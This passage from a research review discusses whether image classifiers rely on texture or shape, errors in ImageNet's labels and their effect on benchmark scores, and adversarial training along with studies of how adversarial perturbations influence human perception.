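Still, people and networks were shown the same images, with the texture covering the background, and only the networks classified most of them by texture. That difference needs an explanation, even if "preference for texture" turns out to be the wrong one.

### Removing one cue at a time

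Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time instead of putting cues in conflict. They used 800 ordinary photographs in 16 categories and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also disrupted the shapes of parts. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges weakened the texture, and conversion to greyscale removed the colour. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from written category names instead of icons, with a button for "not clear".

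The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals. CLIP is a model trained to match pictures with captions.

| | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

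The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy from the fine shuffle than from the smoothing, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape, such as the contours of parts. When they tested ImageNet's 1,000 classes separately, the same held for 88% of them. The exceptions included corn, guacamole and stone walls, which look much the same after shuffling.

However, the two treatments weren't equally strong. By the team's measures, the smoothing left about half of the texture, while the fine shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet, which may themselves reduce a network's accuracy. We therefore can't judge which cue matters more by comparing the drops to 80% and 28%. The comparison with people is more reliable because they saw the same altered pictures. The basic ResNet-50 depended more than people did on every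 cue, including texture.

Training the same network with the modern recipe, which alters the training pictures in more varied ways and runs for longer, more than doubled the share of accuracy it kept after the fine shuffle. Networks also differed by subject matter, with those trained on aerial photographs relying more on texture and those trained on medical images relying more on colour.

Kim and colleagues replaced the hybrids with 6,000 images that present either shape or texture as purely as possible. The images cover ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as "hourglass", and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as "brain coral". The researchers' score uses the rank of the right label among all of a network's labels, so the right label counts for more in second place than in hundredth. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49, almost exactly even, compared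 with 0.77 on the hybrids.

That even result arose partly because they chose classes and cues so that networks would recognise both shapes and textures, which pushes the score towards the middle. Convolutional networks still did better on the textures, averaging 63% correct, against 46% for the shapes. Perhaps more usefully, among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, the more accurate ones tended to be better at using both cues. A network can therefore be good at using both shape and texture, although in the original score every gain for one counts as a loss for the other.

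### One set of pieces, two animals

A direct test of whether a classifier recognizes whole shapes requires pictures that can't be identified from their small pieces. Doshi and colleagues made 72 pairs of such pictures. Both pictures in a pair contain the same 16 square pieces, arranged to show, say, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. The team used an image generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step. At each step, the program calculated how to make the pieces look more like a wolf in one arrangement and more like an elephant in the other, then combined the two corrections.

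A model gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly from a list of nine, so guessing would succeed about once in 81 pairs. The BagNets got between one and four pairs right, which suggests that the joins between pieces don't reveal the answer. ResNet-50 got 12. Two transformers had nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, about 75% and 76%, but the one trained on labelled photographs got 17 pairs, while SigLIP, trained on pictures with captions, got 56. The best models came close to the human score.

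The pictures look like paintings in black on grey, so a model that has seen many paintings online may have an advantage for that reason alone. But Doshi and colleagues also examined the networks' internal responses. In ResNet-50, two pictures made of the same pieces produced more similar responses than two pictures of the same animal, up to the last layer. In the later layers of a high-scoring model trained with captions, pictures of the same animal produced the more similar responses. DINOv2, another good model, scored far worse when they restricted each patch in its middle layers to information from its close neighbours, but restricting each patch to information from further away made little difference.

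Training on repainted pictures had greatly raised shape bias, but it barely changed the number of pairs that networks got right. Those networks had apparently learned to ignore texture without learning much about how an animal's parts fit together.

### Training that starts with poor eyesight

Newborn babies see a blurred, low-contrast world with little colour. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (2025), Lu, Thorat and colleagues imitated this in training. They collected measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25 and degraded the training photographs to match, so the pictures grew sharper, higher in contrast and more colourful as training went on. All tests used normal pictures.

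A ResNet-50 trained in the usual way on 1.5 million photographs had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. One version of the new training raised these to 0.70 and 65.0%. One stronger setting raised shape bias to 0.83 but lowered accuracy by about four points, and another raised shape bias to 0.90. Contrast mattered most. Varying only the contrast produced a shape bias of 0.73, while varying only the blur produced 0.41. Applying the same degradations in random order had a weaker effect.

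Besides the hybrids, Lu and colleagues used pictures in which the elements of a scene form a hidden shape, much as clouds can form a face. The usual ResNet-50 identified the hidden shape in 8.7% of these pictures, and one trained on repainted photographs in 14.3%. The version with the strongest developmental settings did best, but still identified only 36.2%. These hidden shapes often stand out when a viewer squints, so early training on coarse pictures may help with this test in particular. The low score of the network trained on repainted photographs supports the researchers' warning that a high shape bias doesn't prove that a network recognises objects by their shape.

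### What remains of the original claim

Many networks trained on ImageNet do follow the texture in hybrid images that people classify by shape, as Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2018. The size of the gap between networks and people is uncertain because it depends on how much of the image the texture covers and which answers the test allows. The results of Burgert and colleagues are also evidence against a fixed preference for texture in convolutional networks, but the 2018 paper had already attributed the preference to the training data.

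There is now less reason to think that a network that follows texture when cues conflict also recognises ordinary objects by texture. The same doubt applies to explaining the ImageNet-A errors by texture. It is better supported that networks like the basic ResNet-50 judge by small pieces of the picture and make little use of their arrangement. Such a piece may be a patch of fur or the edge of an ear, and whether we call it texture or local shape is partly a choice of words. A result of 12 pairs out of 72 is poor for a network that labels three-quarters of ImageNet's photographs correctly, since SigLIP, with similar accuracy, managed 56.

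## Errors in ImageNet's own labels

All the ImageNet scores so far count a prediction as correct when it matches the image's label. Some of those labels are wrong, so some of a classifier's apparent errors are correct answers. Classifiers also sometimes get credit for repeating a labeller's mistake.

### Where the labels came from

ImageNet's builders searched the web for each category by name and kept the pictures that a clear majority of paid workers accepted as examples of it. The builders did not ask the workers which of the 1,000 labels best fitted each picture, so its label is usually the search term that found it.

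Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, trace several kinds of error to this procedure. A worker asked whether a picture shows a quill may accept a feather boa, because the worker isn't offered the label "feather boa". A school bus was labeled "passenger car" in the same way. Other photographs show several objects but have only one label. One picture labeled "zucchini" also shows broccoli, a cucumber, an orange, a lemon and a banana, so a classifier that answers "broccoli" is marked wrong.

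Some ImageNet categories overlap. There are separate labels for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and for "laptop" and "notebook", with no visible difference between the pictures. Other categories have the wrong name. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov et al., 2026) reports that almost all the "black-footed ferret" pictures show domestic ferrets, not the endangered wild species.

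### Counting the wrong labels

Checking 50,000 validation images by hand takes a lot of work, so the earlier audits used classifiers to choose which images to check. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used a ResNet-50's predictions to flag the 5,440 images with the least plausible labels. For each image, five online workers chose ImageNet's label, the algorithm's suggestion, both or neither. Fewer than three workers chose ImageNet's label for 2,916 images, or 5.8% of the validation set.

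That figure is a minimum, because the workers saw only flagged images. When experts examined a sample of the others, they found fault with 16% of the labels, which raised the estimate for the whole set to about 20%. But that estimate includes pictures for which both labels were right. If we leave those out, the experts' figures imply that the label on file is wrong for roughly 9% of images.

Beyer and colleagues collected label suggestions from six classifiers and kept ImageNet's existing label whenever all six agreed with it, so they couldn't catch a labelling mistake that all six repeated. For the remaining 24,889 images, five workers judged each candidate label, seeing up to eight at a time.

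Volkov and colleagues re-annotated the whole validation set. Seven people trained for the task worked through related categories together, and studied what the pictures in a category showed before labelling any of them. They found 12% of the labels wrong, because the image showed one other thing on ImageNet's list (5.5%), several other things on the list (2.8%) or nothing on the list (3.8%). The annotators traced one photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" to a wildlife biologist in Utah and found that it showed a sidewinder, an American snake that looks nearly the same.

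| Audit | Images that people checked | Labels found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues, online workers | 5,440 flagged images | at least 5.8% |
| Northcutt and colleagues, experts | a sample of 1,934 | about 20%, or 9% without the "both" cases |
| Beyer and colleagues | 24,889 on which a classifier disagreed | 10% |
| Volkov and colleagues | all 50,000 | 12% |

The audits agree fairly well once they count the same thing, but much less on how many pictures show several listed objects. Beyer's team put this at 15% and Volkov's at 33%, partly because Volkov's annotators first labelled every object they could find, including some only a few dozen pixels wide. They later decided to label only what a person notices at first sight, because otherwise the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked.

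### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a test has 1,000 images, each with one right answer, and 60 of the labels are wrong. A classifier matches the label on file 920 times, so its reported accuracy is 92%. If it repeated m of the wrong labels and gave the right answer for r of the mislabelled images, the number of answers that are really right is

920 − m + r

Suppose a classifier's answers match the labels on 920 of 1,000 images, for a reported accuracy of 92%, but 60 of the 1,000 labels are wrong. If the classifier repeated none of the wrong labels and classified all 60 of those images correctly, it got 980 images right, or 98%. If it repeated all 60 wrong labels, it got 860 right, or 86%. Reported and true accuracy are the same only if the number of wrong labels it repeated equals the number of mislabeled images it classified correctly.

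A classifier's scores on the old and new labels can be surprisingly close. EVA-02, a transformer that did best of the classifiers Volkov and colleagues tested, scored 91.33% on the old labels and 91.38% on the new ones, leaving out images that show nothing on ImageNet's list of categories. The wrong labels still affected the old score, but in two ways that nearly cancelled. Of the remaining images, 4,150 had a wrong label on file. The published scores imply that EVA-02 gave a right answer for about 1,400 of these, which counted as errors under the old labels. It also matched 43,943 labels on file, of which at most 42,571 can have been correct, so it was marked right for matching a wrong label at least 1,370 times.

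### Learning the labellers' habits

EVA-02 chose the same wrong label as the labellers for at least a third of the mislabelled images. With 1,000 labels to choose from, this would almost never happen if its mistakes were unrelated to theirs. Some of the overlap is presumably because sidewinders resemble horned vipers, which both networks and people can confuse. But the training photographs got their labels in the same way as the test photographs, so if the labellers regularly filed sidewinders under the wrong name, training would reward a network for doing the same. The experiments with deliberately wrong training labels showed that networks readily learn such labels when they follow a pattern.

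Beyer and colleagues tested whether classifiers learn ImageNet's labelling habits, using pictures with several valid labels. Most photographs labelled "desktop computer", for example, also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A classifier that recognised everything and picked one of the valid labels at random would match ImageNet's label 30% of the time. Two of the best classifiers of 2020 matched it 71% of the time, so they had learned which of the valid labels ImageNet tends to use.

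Beating random choice shows fairly little, though, because a classifier that always named the most prominent object would also do it if the labels tended to go to prominent objects, and there would be nothing wrong with that. Pairs like "sunglass" and "sunglasses" are a clearer case. If the two categories really don't differ visibly, a classifier can beat chance only by picking up accidents of how the builders collected the pictures.

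Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 networks using only images for which workers had agreed on a corrected label. NASNet, a large network, came first on the old labels and 29th on the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. They suggest that large networks learn labelling errors that small ones can't fit. I think much of this reversal comes from how the images were selected. They were chosen because a ResNet-50's predictions differed from their labels, and each corrected label was the alternative that the algorithm had derived from those predictions. This favours the ResNet-50, which rose to second place, and probably the related ResNet-18. On the full validation set, correcting the labels left the ranking of the 34 networks largely unchanged.

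### Multimodal models on corrected labels

A multimodal model takes images and text and answers in free text. It usually hasn't been trained to reproduce ImageNet's labelling patterns, so corrected labels should raise its score more than that of a model that has. Kisel and colleagues tested this on 31,250 validation images from 625 categories, leaving out most wild animals because they are hard to label. They matched free-text answers to the label closest in meaning, using a numerical measure of similarity.

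| Model | Old labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 (multimodal) | 37.1% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3-VL (multimodal) | 68.7% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o (multimodal) | 76.4% | 82.4% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version (trained on captions) | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| EVA-02 (trained on ImageNet labels) | 90.1% | 90.0% |

The gap between GPT-4o and EVA-02 shrank from nearly 14 points to under 8. Part of the gain was automatic, because the study counted any answer as right for the 4.3% of images that show none of the listed categories. Volkov and colleagues excluded such images and still found the same pattern across all 1,000 categories. The accuracy of GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. At least a quarter of that gain came from images where the original label was valid but GPT-5.4 had named something else that was also present.

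The annotators in both studies saw suggestions from other models while they worked, which may have biased the new labels towards the answers such models tend to give. An expert relabelled four categories from the weasel family, which offers some reassurance. On 159 of these images, GPT-4o scored 64% and EVA-02 scored 74% under the old labels, while under the expert's labels GPT-4o scored 84% and EVA-02 scored 81%.

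How a model is asked to classify an image can matter more than the labels. On a sample of 625 images, GPT-4o chose the recorded label 99.6% of the time when the three other options were random, 90.7% when they were categories that EVA-02 often confuses, and 74.7% when it had to choose from all 1,000 names. In another test, GPT-4o received ten pictures at a time. Its accuracy on the old labels was 76% when the pictures were mixed and rose to 86% when all ten came from one category, because it tended to give the whole batch the same label. An ImageNet score for a multimodal model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the test was set up.

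### When the annotators looked again

Kisel and colleagues also checked their own corrections on the 2,972 images whose new labels did not include the original ImageNet label. For each image, annotators saw four answers in random order, without being told the source of each: the original label, the first-round annotation, GPT-4o's answer and SigLIP 2's answer. The same GPT-4o answers were right on about 34% of these images when measured against the first-round labels and 55% when measured against the second-round labels.

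Two rounds of human labelling had already contradicted each other on every image in this set, so it consists of difficult pictures and human mistakes, and neither figure measures GPT-4o's general accuracy. Where GPT-4o disagreed with the first-round labels, the annotators now adopted its answer about half the time, either alone or together with an earlier label.

The annotators had trained for the task and could discuss difficult cases with one another. Yet when they reviewed the disputed images to which they had given a single label, they judged 51% of those labels completely wrong. The rejected labels covered about 500 images, or 1.6% of everything they had labelled, so they don't discredit the whole re-annotation. But nobody rechecked the images on which the first round had agreed with the file, and those may contain errors too. The second round may also be wrong in places, since a plausible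 answer on the screen can sway someone who doesn't know that it came from a model.

"Human accuracy" on ImageNet depends a good deal on which people we mean and what help they had. On a second look, the same annotators accept some of the answers we would count as a model's errors.

### Was the rebuilt test set harder?

Human judgments also caused problems in ImageNetV2, the new test set on which Recht and colleagues found accuracy 11 to 14 points lower. To make the new pictures as easy to recognise as the old ones, they had about ten workers judge whether each picture showed its category. They then chose new pictures that workers had accepted as often as the old ones.

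In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argue that this matching accidentally made the new set harder. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of how clear a picture is, and pictures with the same score are more likely to be clear if they come from a collection with more clear pictures. Suppose that 90% of workers would accept a clear picture and 50% an unclear one, and that 90% of the original ImageNet pictures are clear but only half of the fresh candidates from Flickr are. Among pictures that got exactly eight votes out of ten, about 98% of the ImageNet ones would be clear, compared with 82% of the candidates. Even with perfectly matched acceptance rates, the new set would therefore contain more unclear pictures and be harder.

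Engstrom and colleagues then asked 40 workers about each picture. The workers accepted the old pictures 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%, although the new set had scored slightly higher in the original measurements. After correcting for the bias, the team estimates that 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the average 11.7-point drop in accuracy remain unexplained.

Most of the drop therefore seems to come from harder pictures. Recht's team likewise found that accuracy recovered when they kept only the easiest candidates. The two groups disagree more about whether the new set was a fair replica than about what caused the drop. The classifiers did get the harder pictures wrong more often, but most of the drop isn't evidence that they fail on new pictures of equal difficulty.

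Label errors may also explain some of the remaining 3.6 points. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of ImageNetV2's 10,000 labels are wrong, based on how often GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 agree with each other but not with the label. Some of these pictures may contain a second valid object, but ImageNetV2 allows only one label per picture.

Recht's team found little sign that researchers had tuned their models to the old test images. Each extra point of accuracy on those images went with about 1.1 extra points on the new set. But the replication can't rule out that the models had learned the labellers' habits, because the team deliberately copied the original labelling procedure.

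### What a high score establishes

Because about 12% of the labels are wrong, a one-point difference between two leading classifiers means very little, and a comparison between a multimodal model and one trained on ImageNet's labels is even less informative. Larger differences between similar networks are more reliable. No classifier reaches 90% accuracy just by learning ImageNet's labelling habits. To label a picture "desktop computer" rather than "monitor", it must first respond to something that distinguishes such pictures from those in the 998 other categories. On the 28,685 images for which the new annotators found one listed object and agreed with ImageNet's label, EVA-02 gave that label 96.9% of the time. These pictures are probably easier than average, but this is still a very good result for photographs collected the way ImageNet's were.

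Correcting the labels doesn't remove all the classifiers' errors. Beyer and colleagues showed people the answers that counted as wrong under their new labels. The people accepted some and couldn't decide about others, but even the best classifiers made some clear mistakes.

The photograph that was classified as a manhole cover plainly shows a dragonfly, so its label is right. The students who assembled ImageNet-A had removed pictures that also contained an object from another of its categories, and "dragonfly" and "manhole cover" don't overlap. Wrong labels in the training set are also an unlikely cause. Labelling mistakes mostly follow confusions that people make, such as mistaking one snake for another or a school bus for a passenger car, and a worker asked whether this photograph showed a manhole cover would have said no.

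## Training against perturbations, and pictures that mislead people too

Better labels wouldn't make a network harder to attack, because ordinary training computes the loss only on the original photographs, not on versions with slightly changed pixels. Adversarial training includes those changed versions in the loss. This makes networks more robust but somewhat less accurate on ordinary images. Changes that mislead the resulting networks also often mislead people, a side effect few expected.

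### Minimising the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the aim of adversarial training as a single problem. Training should find the weights θ that make this quantity as small as possible:

average over photographs x with labels y of [ max over allowed changes δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The part in brackets is an attack, which searches for the change within the budget that most increases the network's error. The rest is ordinary training on the attacked pictures.

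Suppose that with one set of weights, a classifier assigns a 95% probability to "cat" for a photograph of a cat, but an attacker can lower that to 2% by altering the image. With another set, the probability is 80%, and the attacker can lower it only to 60%. Ordinary training favors the first set because its loss on the original photograph is 0.05, compared with 0.22 for the second. Adversarial training uses the loss after the attack, which is 3.91 for the first set and 0.51 for the second, so it favors the second.

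For CIFAR-10, the team allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. One training step then runs as follows:

1. Take a small batch of photographs and their labels.
2. Move each photograph to a random starting point within the budget.
3. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value is now more than 8 away from the original, set it back to the nearest permitted value.
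5. Repeat the previous two operations until the picture has moved seven times.
6. Adjust the weights as in ordinary training, using the altered pictures with their original labels.

The resetting in the fourth operation is called projection. If a pixel value was 120 in the photograph, it must stay between 112 and 128. Suppose it starts at 117, each step moves it by 2, and the gradient always points upwards. After five steps it reaches 127. The sixth takes it to 129, which the projection resets to 128, and the seventh also ends at 128. If the budget instead limits the straight-line length of the change, the projection shrinks the whole change. For a change of length 4 and a budget of 3, the computer multiplies every part of the change by three-quarters.

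The seven moves need seven gradient calculations before the one that adjusts the weights, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation.

It isn't obvious that this procedure solves the stated problem, because the computer adjusts the weights as if the worst alteration of each picture were fixed, when it actually changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem implies that the adjustment is still in a direction that lowers the worst-case loss, provided that the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for these networks, so Mądry and colleagues rely instead on the observation that the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily during training.

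They also tested whether the attack misses much worse changes. For five pictures each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they restarted the search from 100,000 random points within the budget. The searches ended at many different alterations, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjecture that a network that resists this attack will resist any attack that uses only gradients. The restarts make this plausible, though they can't rule out a rare, much worse alteration that gradients don't lead to.

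Two shortcuts failed. When the team trained networks against the single gradient step that had made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon, using a large perturbation budget, the networks learned to handle that step but had no resistance to repeated ones. When the team trained very small networks against the full attack, they gave every picture the same label, although ordinary training could make the same networks accurate.

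### What the training costs

The team's largest CIFAR-10 network labelled 95.2% of unaltered test pictures correctly after ordinary training but 87.3% after adversarial training, so it made more than two and a half times as many errors. One reason is that adversarial training discourages the network from using non-robust features, which help it classify ordinary photographs.

The table shows what the network gained in exchange. All the attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 steps.

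| Attack on the adversarially trained network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| One gradient step | 56.1% |
| 7 steps | 50.0% |
| 20 steps | 45.8% |
| 7 steps, calculated on another adversarially trained copy | 64.2% |
| 7 steps, calculated on an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |

Robust accuracy is the accuracy that remains when an attacker may change every test picture within the budget. Experiments give only an upper limit on it, because an attack that fails to find an error doesn't prove that there is none. The drop from 56.1% to 45.8% as the attack takes more steps shows how much the measured figure can depend on the attacker's effort.

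Testing a classifier only against a weak attack can make it look much more robust than it is. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that tested only the single-step attack and reported 70% accuracy on pictures whose pixel values could change by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change values by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same plain grey, and then no classifier can do better than guess.

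On MNIST, adversarial training only slightly reduced accuracy on unaltered digits, from 99.2% with ordinary training to 98.8%. The strongest attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.3 lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy only to 89.3%. Ink and paper are still easy to tell apart after a change of that size.

These results are from 2017, and 45.8% isn't the limit for adversarial training today. Mądry and colleagues expected larger networks to do better. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) cites later studies in which networks of several designs became more robust as their training sets grew.

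### Why robustness may not carry over

Adversarial training shows a network only the changes that a set limit allows, and different limits allow quite different changes. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture may move by up to 8/255, the longest possible change has a straight-line length of about 1.74. A change that moves just four values by half their range has a length of only 1, but it moves each of them about 16 times as far as the limit allows, so training included nothing like it.

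The reverse also happens. Training with a straight-line budget of 0.5 excludes pictures in which every value moves by 8 steps, because that change is more than three times as long as the budget allows.

A network may or may not resist changes outside its training budget, and Mądry and colleagues found both outcomes on MNIST. Their network's accuracy dropped sharply once each pixel could change by slightly more than the 0.3 allowed in training. But it remained quite accurate when they instead limited the straight-line length of the whole change to 4.5, which allowed changes they thought might confuse people. That accuracy is again an upper bound, since a better search might have found more errors.

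Neither kind of budget covers most everyday variation. Turning an object round or moving it to a different background alters many pixel values by large amounts, so training on tiny changes won't necessarily help a network recognize a dragonfly in an unusual place. The adversarially trained network that Hendrycks and colleagues tested on ImageNet-A did slightly worse than the ordinary one.

### A brief look at an altered cat

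So far, this report has assumed that adversarial examples don't affect people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this on 38 people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They saw a picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by flashes of random black-and-white patterns, and pressed one of two buttons. Each session used one pair of categories: cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage.

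To make the perturbations, the team attacked ten networks at once and kept only the pictures that fooled all of them. They also gave the networks a first layer that blurred the picture toward its edges, as the eye does. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is enough to notice.

A noticeable perturbation might cause mistakes just by spoiling the picture, so as a control the team turned the perturbation upside down before adding it. This keeps its strength and general look but breaks its fit with the picture. In two networks held back for testing, the upside-down version changed at most 1.5% of answers, while the upright one succeeded 57% to 89% of the time.

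People also made more mistakes with the proper version. The 2018 paper shows the size of the difference only in a chart, but Veerabadran and colleagues give numbers for what appears to be the same experiment, since the participants match group by group. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than in the control (95% confidence interval), an effect of about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

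In another condition, both available answers were wrong. For example, participants had to choose "cat" or "dog" for a picture of an airplane that the team had perturbed towards "dog". They chose the target more often than chance for all three pairs of answers. Poor picture quality alone wouldn't explain this, because it gives no reason to prefer one wrong answer over the other.

One of the networks held back for testing was adversarially trained on a mixture of ordinary and perturbed ImageNet pictures. It scored 77.6% on ordinary ImageNet, almost the same as the standard version's 78.0%. But it got only 6% to 17% of the perturbed pictures right, about as few as an ordinary ResNet-50, so the training gave no visible protection against changes of this size.

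Elsayed and colleagues judged that people with unlimited time would generally still see the original animal. They suggest that people may become more robust with time because the brain has many feedback connections, which need time to act and which the networks lack. The networks' perturbations might also poorly match the way people see when they have time. Later, 50 people did the cat and dog task without a time limit, and made errors on 13.5% of the properly perturbed pictures and 8.9% of the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that some of the effect may come from perturbations covering important parts of the animal.

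### Small changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues tested smaller changes by showing participants two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and asking which was more like, say, a cat. They didn't ask what the picture showed because people nearly always know. Both versions show the same object, so only the perturbations can guide the choice. Pixel values changed by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps.

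| Pair of pictures | Participants | Choices in the predicted direction, above the 50% expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like, and the same cat made less so | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| Another object made more cat-like, and the same object with that perturbation mirrored | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| Another object made more cat-like, and the same object made more truck-like | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

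The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The team also used categories other than cats and trucks. Each comparison has a weakness that another one makes up for. A perturbation might make a cat look more cat-like just by sharpening the picture, but sharpening can't explain why an omelette looks more like a cat. In the pairs with mirrored perturbations, people might pick whichever picture looks more damaged, but when the team asked about the same pair twice, once about cats and once about trucks, the answers changed with the question.

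The effect on people is real but very small. In the last of these experiments, with changes of 2 steps, people chose the predicted picture 52% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A network that had not been used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. When people only had to say what a single picture showed, they made few errors even with changes of 16 steps.

Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural pictures. In a direct comparison, 396 people thought that perturbations from a transformer looked more like the target than those from a convolutional network. The transformer's perturbations contained more edges, many of them along the outlines of objects. So some of what looks like noise contains faint traces of shape, and people may be responding to those traces.

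### Guessing what the machine said

Other research uses alterations that anyone can see. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reports eight experiments with 1,800 people online. Each picture stayed on screen until the participant answered. In most of the experiments, participants had to guess which label a machine had given the picture.

Many of the pictures were abstract patterns that a computer had evolved until AlexNet confidently gave them a label such as "bagel" or "pinwheel". When people chose between the machine's label and one from another picture, they picked the machine's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. With 48 labels to choose from, 88% of people matched the machine more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone obtained similar results with altered digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer-generated objects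 with misleading surfaces.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, object that "88% of people" suggests far more agreement than there was. A person who matched the machine on two of the 48 pictures counted as agreeing with it, and so did half of those who matched it once. By that measure, 45% of people would count as agreeing with the machine even if they were blindfolded. On average, participants matched it on about 10% of pictures, well above the 2% expected from guessing, but none of the 335 people in the two versions of this experiment matched it on half of the pictures.

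How often people agree with the network also depends heavily on the wrong answers they are offered. One picture that the network labelled "volcano" contains a glowing orange curve. If the alternatives are unrelated things, "volcano" is a sensible guess. Dujmović and colleagues offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which might all involve a glowing curve. They tested 100 people on ten pictures with similar alternatives like these and another 100 with random alternatives. Agreement with the network was 49.8% with random alternatives and 28.5% with similar ones; guessing would give 25%. The network had chosen its label from all 1,000 possible labels with over 99% confidence.

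This suggests that people used a colour or a curve to rule out answers, without recognising the object the network had named. In another experiment, Dujmović and colleagues used 20 pictures on which at least nine of ten networks agreed. When the alternative labels were similar, people chose the networks' label slightly less often than chance. People evidently don't use the patterns those networks share in the same way.

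Zhou and Firestone had anticipated part of this objection. They doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda, and pointed out that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. A classifier's output can't distinguish the two, so a confident "bagel" may only mean that the pattern is more like a bagel than anything else on its list of labels.

The two teams disagree about why people can't see the gibbon. Zhou and Firestone suspect that the cause is the limits of eyes and screens, which would tell us little about how people recognise objects. They must be right about the published panda, because the change is too small to be stored in an ordinary image file. Dujmović and colleagues reply that networks also fail when someone visibly changes an object's colour or pose, so limited eyesight can't be the main difference between people and networks.

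### Perturbations from adversarially trained networks

The perturbations in these experiments came mostly from networks without adversarial training. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 with those from adversarially trained versions of it. They recruited 119 people online, showed them each picture for 200 milliseconds with nothing to mask it afterwards, and asked them to choose one of nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect.

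The largest perturbations in the main comparison had a straight-line length of 30, compared with a typical distance of about 130 between two ImageNet photographs. The team estimated that random changes of up to 30 don't affect what people report.

Perturbations from the ordinary network had almost no effect on people either. But with perturbations from a network trained with a budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. When the team aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in a photograph of the target animal had no effect at this size, presumably because a change of 30 out of 130 leaves the second photograph only about a quarter visible.

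The table puts the changes in these experiments on one scale by converting each limit on single values into the greatest straight-line length it allows. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, this is about 1.5 per brightness step.

| Source of the perturbation | Greatest length | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|
| Veerabadran and colleagues, limit of 2 steps | 3 | 52% predicted choices instead of 50% |
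| Elsayed and colleagues, limit of 32 steps | 49 | 4 to 9 points more errors than the control |
| Gaziv and colleagues, ordinary network | 30 | almost none |
| Gaziv and colleagues, adversarially trained network | 30 | about 90% of answers leave the original category |

The tasks and viewing times differ, so only large differences in the last column mean much. Still, Elsayed's perturbations could be larger than Gaziv's, were on screen for less time, and had far less effect. The pattern of the change seems to matter more than its size. Elsayed's perturbations were made to attack ten networks at once, which may explain why they worked on people when those from a single ordinary ResNet-50 did not.

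Gaziv and colleagues varied the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds and found that the effect on people hardly changed. This counts against the idea that a slightly longer look would let feedback in the brain correct the error, though 800 milliseconds is much less than unlimited time.

### Do robust networks see more as people do?

Gaziv and colleagues think so, at least for this kind of change. People needed perturbations about twice as strong as a similarly trained network did to be misled as often, a much smaller gap than for ordinary networks. Adversarial training did not guarantee this result. It trains a network to ignore very small changes, so any change that still misleads it has to be larger and will probably be visible. But that change could still have been meaningless to people, like the patterns that AlexNet classified as a bagel, because the training doesn't require the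 network to respond to the same patterns as people.

The people in this experiment may not have been wrong. If a perturbation gives a dog the face of a cat, "cat" is a reasonable answer, and the picture isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense, which requires that people still see the right answer. "Fooling people" is therefore a doubtful description of the experiment, but this doesn't weaken the comparison with networks. If a network classifies a picture as a cat only when it contains something like a cat's face, the network uses features much closer to the ones people use.

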